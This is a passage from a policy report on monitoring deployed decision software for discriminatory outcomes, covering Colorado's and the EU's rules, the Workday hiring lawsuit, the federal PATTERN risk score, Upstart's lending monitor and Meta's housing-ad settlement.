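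Colorado's new law deals with part of this problem. From January, the developer must describe a system's known limits and the kinds of data used to train it, and tell users about important updates. Developers and users must both keep records, which may include version numbers and lists of changes, for at least three years. The law does not require either to record group membership or later outcomes, so a user could keep all the required records and still be unable to calculate an error rate.

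Colorado also requires a court that finds unlawful discrimination under state law to divide responsibility between developer and user according to their fault. A contract in which one promises to cover liability for the other's discrimination is generally void. This gives developers a financial reason to look for problems in their software, and employers a reason to ask about them before signing. The rules could also make both more reluctant to record what they find, so a duty to retain monitoring results would have been a useful addition.

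Even with the right data, many organisations do not know how to proceed. For the NIST report, Rao and colleagues held workshops with practitioners and reviewed research. They found wide agreement that deployed systems need monitoring, but they describe best practices, validated methods and shared terminology as "still nascent and scattered". Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. Statistical tests exist, including the betting test, but a hospital or a small employer needs to know which one suits its data and what result should worry it. The EU plans to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin.

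### Who can demand the records

Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by what they can usually see. A company's own staff can inspect the model and its training data. Auditors the company trusts get documents and can run controlled tests. Regulators may get either level of access. Independent researchers and campaigners can only submit cases and observe the answers. The people a system assesses may notice failures the others would not think to look for. Vadlamani and colleagues expect outside tests to matter more because companies are becoming more secretive as competition grows.

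Under the EU's amended AI Act, a national equality body that suspects discrimination can ask the authority supervising AI for documents without starting a lawsuit. If necessary, that authority must get them from the provider or deployer. The equality body can obtain only records that the Act requires someone to create. This provision gives journalists and researchers no right to request documents.

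The EU's central AI Office can do more in the cases it supervises, such as when a company builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model. The office can enter business premises, copy records, and order a company to explain its system and preserve data. A company that refuses may face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. The office largely does not supervise courts, police forces and banks, so oversight of their systems depends on national authorities.

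In the United States, a lawsuit is often the only way for people outside a company to force it to hand over data. The best-known current case concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, he said the software had rejected him 80 to 100 times. Workday denies the claims.

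The case has moved slowly, mostly in the applicants' favour:

- In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to pursue a nationwide claim on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over. The Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that he had to meet only a low standard at this stage, by alleging that Workday's scoring and ranking amounted to a single policy.
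- In 2026 the court ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. As HR Dive explains, Workday had argued that the law protects only employees in such cases, and two federal appeals courts elsewhere had agreed with that reading.
- In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed, along with a disability claim by a woman who has asthma and has survived cancer. The woman says that the software used signs such as gaps left by medical treatment. Lin dismissed a race claim on procedural grounds, and a claim about Workday's own hiring.
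- On 6 July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated. But according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the 2025 order opened the way to discovery, in which each side can demand relevant records from the other. Workday could have to produce scores from many employers, a collection that no single employer holds. The applicants would then need to match those scores to ages and hiring decisions, and only the employers have some of that information.

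Litigation is a poor substitute for monitoring. More than three years after Mobley sued, the public still has no figures on how the software treats older applicants. Courts can seal commercially sensitive evidence, and many cases settle before anyone publishes the data. Someone must also suspect that software caused the harm before they can sue over it. The threat of a lawsuit may work better, because a company that expects to defend its figures in court has a reason to calculate them first.

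A court can also stop a system without needing statistics on bias. Galdón-Clavell cites the Dutch case of SyRI, a program that searched for possible welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled the program unlawful because it violated the right to private life.

### PATTERN and the federal prisons

In the United States, the First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to recheck PATTERN every year and publish the results. PATTERN is a score that estimates the risk that someone in federal prison will reoffend after release. People rated minimum or low risk can use credits earned in prison programmes to move to home confinement or supervised release sooner, so a score that is too high can keep someone in prison longer. The Justice Department, which also runs the federal prisons, pays through its research arm for outside researchers to do the checks.

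The researchers compare scores with whether people reoffended within three years of release, counting a new arrest or a return to federal prison as reoffending. In 2021 they reported that the tool ranked people well overall, but that its general score overstated the risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people. The review also uncovered mistakes in how the tool calculated scores. In 2022 the department introduced a corrected version and changed the cut-offs so that more people would count as low risk, but it did not set separate cut-offs by race. Later reports still found differences between groups in how well the score predicted reoffending.

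The yearly check therefore led to a change that affected release dates, though it did not remove the problem. The check may also have understated the problem. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, rearrest figures exaggerate how many of them reoffend, and the tool would overestimate their risk by more than the researchers could measure.

### Upstart's lending model

Upstart is an American company whose software helps banks decide on personal loans, using information such as education and employment as well as credit history. A consumer group accused it of charging graduates of a historically Black university more. Upstart then made an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to have the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as a monitor. The firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

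The monitor compared approval rates by race and found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants. It then looked for a version of the model that would narrow the gap and still predict defaults well. This matters in US law because a lender may have trouble justifying a disparity that it could have reduced with little loss of accuracy. The monitor and the company disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up, and how to tell a real loss of accuracy from random variation. They had not agreed on the alternative model when the arrangement ended.

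Upstart had given outsiders far more access than most lenders do, and the public learned about a gap it would not otherwise have seen. But no court or regulator had ordered the monitoring, so when the two sides disagreed, nobody could settle the dispute. A better arrangement would have set the acceptable loss of accuracy before anyone saw the alternatives, or named someone to decide.

### Meta's housing adverts

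In June 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of breaking housing law, partly because its software used traits such as race and sex when choosing who would see a housing advert. A court settlement required Meta to change its system. Meta built a program that compares the people who have seen an advert with the larger group eligible to see it, and adjusts later delivery to make the two groups more similar. For example, if women are half of the eligible audience but account for 60% of the advert's views, the gap is ten percentage points.

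The settlement set targets for this measure. By the end of 2023, the gap had to be no more than ten points for 91.7% of the housing adverts covered when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. Meta and the department agreed that the consulting company Guidehouse would check the results, and the court was to oversee the settlement until June 2026.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) later tested the program from outside by buying adverts. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, they found that it reduced the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement counted views instead of individuals and did not stop Meta from narrowing a gap by showing an advert to fewer people in the group that had seen it more. The researchers built an alternative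 that narrowed the gaps while reaching more people in every group, so the extra cost was avoidable.

Suppose an advert for a home used to reach 600 women and 400 men and now reaches 400 of each. The gap has closed only because 200 fewer women see the advert, and no men have benefited. A monitor that checked only the settlement's target would record this as a success.

In two of these three cases the monitoring stemmed from a legal obligation, and in those two the organisation changed its system. This suggests that compulsion made the difference, but three cases are too few to establish this. Moving PATTERN's cut-offs was also easier than replacing a commercial lending model, which may explain part of the difference. None of the three cases had a comparison group, so nobody knows how many people got an earlier release, a loan or a home because of the monitoring.

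### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Monitoring costs money, and small organisations bear the heaviest burden. The EU cited the burden of compliance as a reason for postponing its rules, and some New York employers stopped using their software to avoid an audit. But costs vary widely with what a law requires. Keeping the score, decision and model version for each case costs little when the software already produces them, but searching for a fairer model, as Upstart's monitor did, takes specialists months. It makes sense to require basic records from everyone and reserve the expensive work for systems that affect many people or show a worrying gap.

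Governments also have to pay for enforcement. Colorado set aside $46,190 for the first financial year of its new law, based on one extra employee working two days a week. That person cannot check many of the businesses in the state that use such software. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give companies 60 days to correct a violation before taking them to court. Companies may still comply to avoid bad publicity or a discrimination lawsuit, but New York's experience gives little reason to count on it.

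Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold a formula than to withhold error rates. ProPublica measured COMPAS's errors without its formula, and the researchers who bought adverts from Meta did not see its code. Colorado lets developers withhold trade secrets from their customers but requires them to tell the customers they have done so. That rule is reasonable for source code, but withholding the result of a fairness test would be much harder to justify, because a rival could not copy a hiring tool by learning that it selects women at 76% of the rate for men.

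Secrecy makes it harder to find the cause of a disparity. Upstart's monitor could look for a better model because it had access to the company's data, but the Barcelona auditors had no access to the vendor's data. An independent auditor can look for causes under a confidentiality agreement that protects the vendor's method from competitors but leaves the auditor free to publish results by group.

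Box-ticking is the most serious of the three objections, because a harmless-looking audit can protect a bad system from criticism. New York's law makes this easy because it lets employers decide whether they need an audit and doesn't require them to change anything, whatever the result. Whoever funds an audit can also narrow its scope. Galdón-Clavell reports that her funding conditions restricted the Barcelona audit to bias, although an initial review had also identified possible privacy and governance risks.

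PATTERN's yearly report could also have become a formality. It had an advantage over most audits in New York because the law required a new report each year, whatever the previous results, and the department that received it could change the cut-offs. The people affected by those cut-offs still had to wait until the researchers checked the tool, three years after the First Step Act became law.
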